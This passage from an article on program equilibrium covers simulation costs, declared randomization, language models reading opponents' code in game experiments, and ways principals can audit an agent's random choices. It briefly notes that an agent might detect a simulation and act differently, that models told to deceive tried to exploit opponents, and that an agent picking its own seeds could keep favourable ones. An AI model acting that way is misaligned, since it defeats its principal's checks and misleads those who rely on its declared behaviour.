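Alice now averages $16,250 and the company $25,000. If the fee fell to $3,500, she would simulate just as often, because her probability of simulating has to keep the company indifferent between cooperating and defecting, and the company's payoffs haven't changed. The company would instead defect half as often. There is still an equilibrium in which she expects defection and walks away.

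Kovařík and colleagues prove that cheap simulation creates an equilibrium that is better for both players in nearly every game where the only obstacle to cooperation is a lack of trust in the simulated player. The effects are different elsewhere:

- In zero-sum games, only the simulator can gain. Oesterheld told Filan that trading firms keep their algorithms secret for this reason.
- The ability to simulate can hurt the simulator. In one example, the simulated player has an action that is always best for it, and the simulator's reply gives the simulator 2 and the other player 1. If the simulator can look first, the other player can commit to a different action, to which the best reply gives the simulator 1 and the other player 2.
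- Simulation can hurt both. Two partners could earn 100 each from a joint project, after which one of them protects its share with a random four-letter password. If the other can predict the password, it will steal the money, so the project never starts.

An agent can reveal the odds of each password it might choose, as long as the choice itself stays unpredictable. In their 2024 paper, Kovařík and colleagues let the simulator learn the odds but not the draw, which makes passwords safe again. But it also makes trust harder to establish. In their version of the investment game, if Alice trusts Bob's robot, they each gain $20,000 when it cooperates, and she loses $100,000 to him when it defects. Bob can program the robot to cooperate just over 83 percent of the time, the lowest rate at which trusting it is still worthwhile for Alice. Her expected gain from trusting it is then close to zero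 and doesn't cover the cost of simulating, so she stops simulating and cooperation collapses.

Cooperation can survive if Alice also has a cautious option, which earns each of them $10,000 if the robot cooperates and costs her only $25,000 if it defects. If the robot cooperated less than about 88 percent of the time, she would switch to this option and Bob would earn less. He therefore usually submits a robot that cooperates at about that rate, and both of them profit if simulation is cheap. He still sometimes submits one that always defects, which gives her a reason to keep simulating.

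All these results assume that the simulated agent is the one that later acts. The 2023 paper warns that the other party might hand over fake code or change its code afterwards, and that a capable agent might notice it is in a simulation and behave differently.

### Language models as readers

Language models could make program equilibrium more practical, because they can recognize what a program does without an exact match or a formal proof. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) uses them as approximate interpreters of an opponent's code.

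Cooperation can survive frequent errors in reading an opponent's code. Suppose an agent reads its opponent's code in the Prisoner's Dilemma, predicts the opponent's action, and plays the same action itself. If its predictions are wrong 12 percent of the time, roughly the error rate of the best model in Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's test, a program that always cooperates with it gets 2.64 on average, and one that always defects gets 1.36. Cooperating scores higher as long as the error rate is below one third. In matching pennies, the same agent would win an average of 76 cents a round from a program that doesn't randomize, but nothing on average from one that tosses a private coin.

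Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had copies of the model Kimi-K2 write programs to play against each other in two games, the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game. In the Coin Game, players move around a grid collecting coins, and a player loses 2 points when the other player takes a coin of their color. Each program could read its opponent's code while running, and after each match the models saw each other's programs and rewrote their own. Each pairing went through ten such rounds, and the researchers repeated the whole process ten times.

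The programs used the opponent's code most in the first round. After that, they relied more on the opponent's moves, while the models read the opponent's code between matches. A second model, acting as a judge, found that only 9.9 percent of the later programs showed no reaction to the opponent's previous program. Models instructed to deceive tried to exploit their opponents most often, but they didn't score much better than those opponents.

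The researchers then used the scores to simulate a population in which more successful types spread. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, either the cooperative or the deceptive type could take over and remain stable. In the Coin Game, models that simply maximized their own score always took over. These experiments suggest that models can use readable code strategically. But both games reward cooperation, so they provide little evidence about games where an agent has to stay unpredictable.

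### Checking a declared mix afterwards

An agent's principal (the person or company it acts for) may want to confirm that the agent used the odds it declared, and an opponent like Column, who is relying on Row's promise, may want to as well. Both can check this using only the agent's past choices. If the draws are independent, the record of those choices reveals nothing about future ones beyond the odds, which are already public.

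When an agent's odds are near one half, the 95 percent margin of error in estimating them from n choices is about 0.98/√n. In Foster's experiments, this was about 9 percentage points for 120 choices and 2.6 points for 1,440. In matching pennies with a dollar at stake, a 9-point bias could cost the agent 18 cents a round, and a 2.6-point bias could cost it about 5 cents.

This affects which promises an agent can usefully make. If Row promises to play Top 49 percent of the time, Column needs to see almost 10,000 of Row's choices to be confident that the true rate is below 50 percent. If Row promises 40 percent instead, about 120 choices are enough. Row's average payoff falls from $44.30 to $38, but that is still about twice what it gets in equilibrium.

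A model can match the overall frequencies and still be completely predictable, as Gemma was when it always chose the first action listed. The check therefore has to sort the choices by everything an opponent could see. Foster compared the choices open-weight models made without reasoning across 12 wordings of the same game at the two higher prize levels. In 35 of 36 cases, the choices differed between wordings by more than chance would explain.

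The order of choices matters too. In 120 fair tosses, the result can change up to 119 times and should change about 49 to 70 times. A model that switches 80 percent of the time, like the most random of the alternating models in Foster's test, would switch about 95 times.

A principal that supplies the random numbers can check every choice exactly. It gives the agent a secret seed for, say, 100 rounds, and afterwards runs the same routine to see whether each action followed the draw. This would expose an agent that draws a random number and then ignores it. The principal can then reveal the old seed to anyone, as long as the next 100 rounds use a new, independently drawn seed. If the agent chose its own seeds, it could try many and keep the one that produced the actions it preferred.
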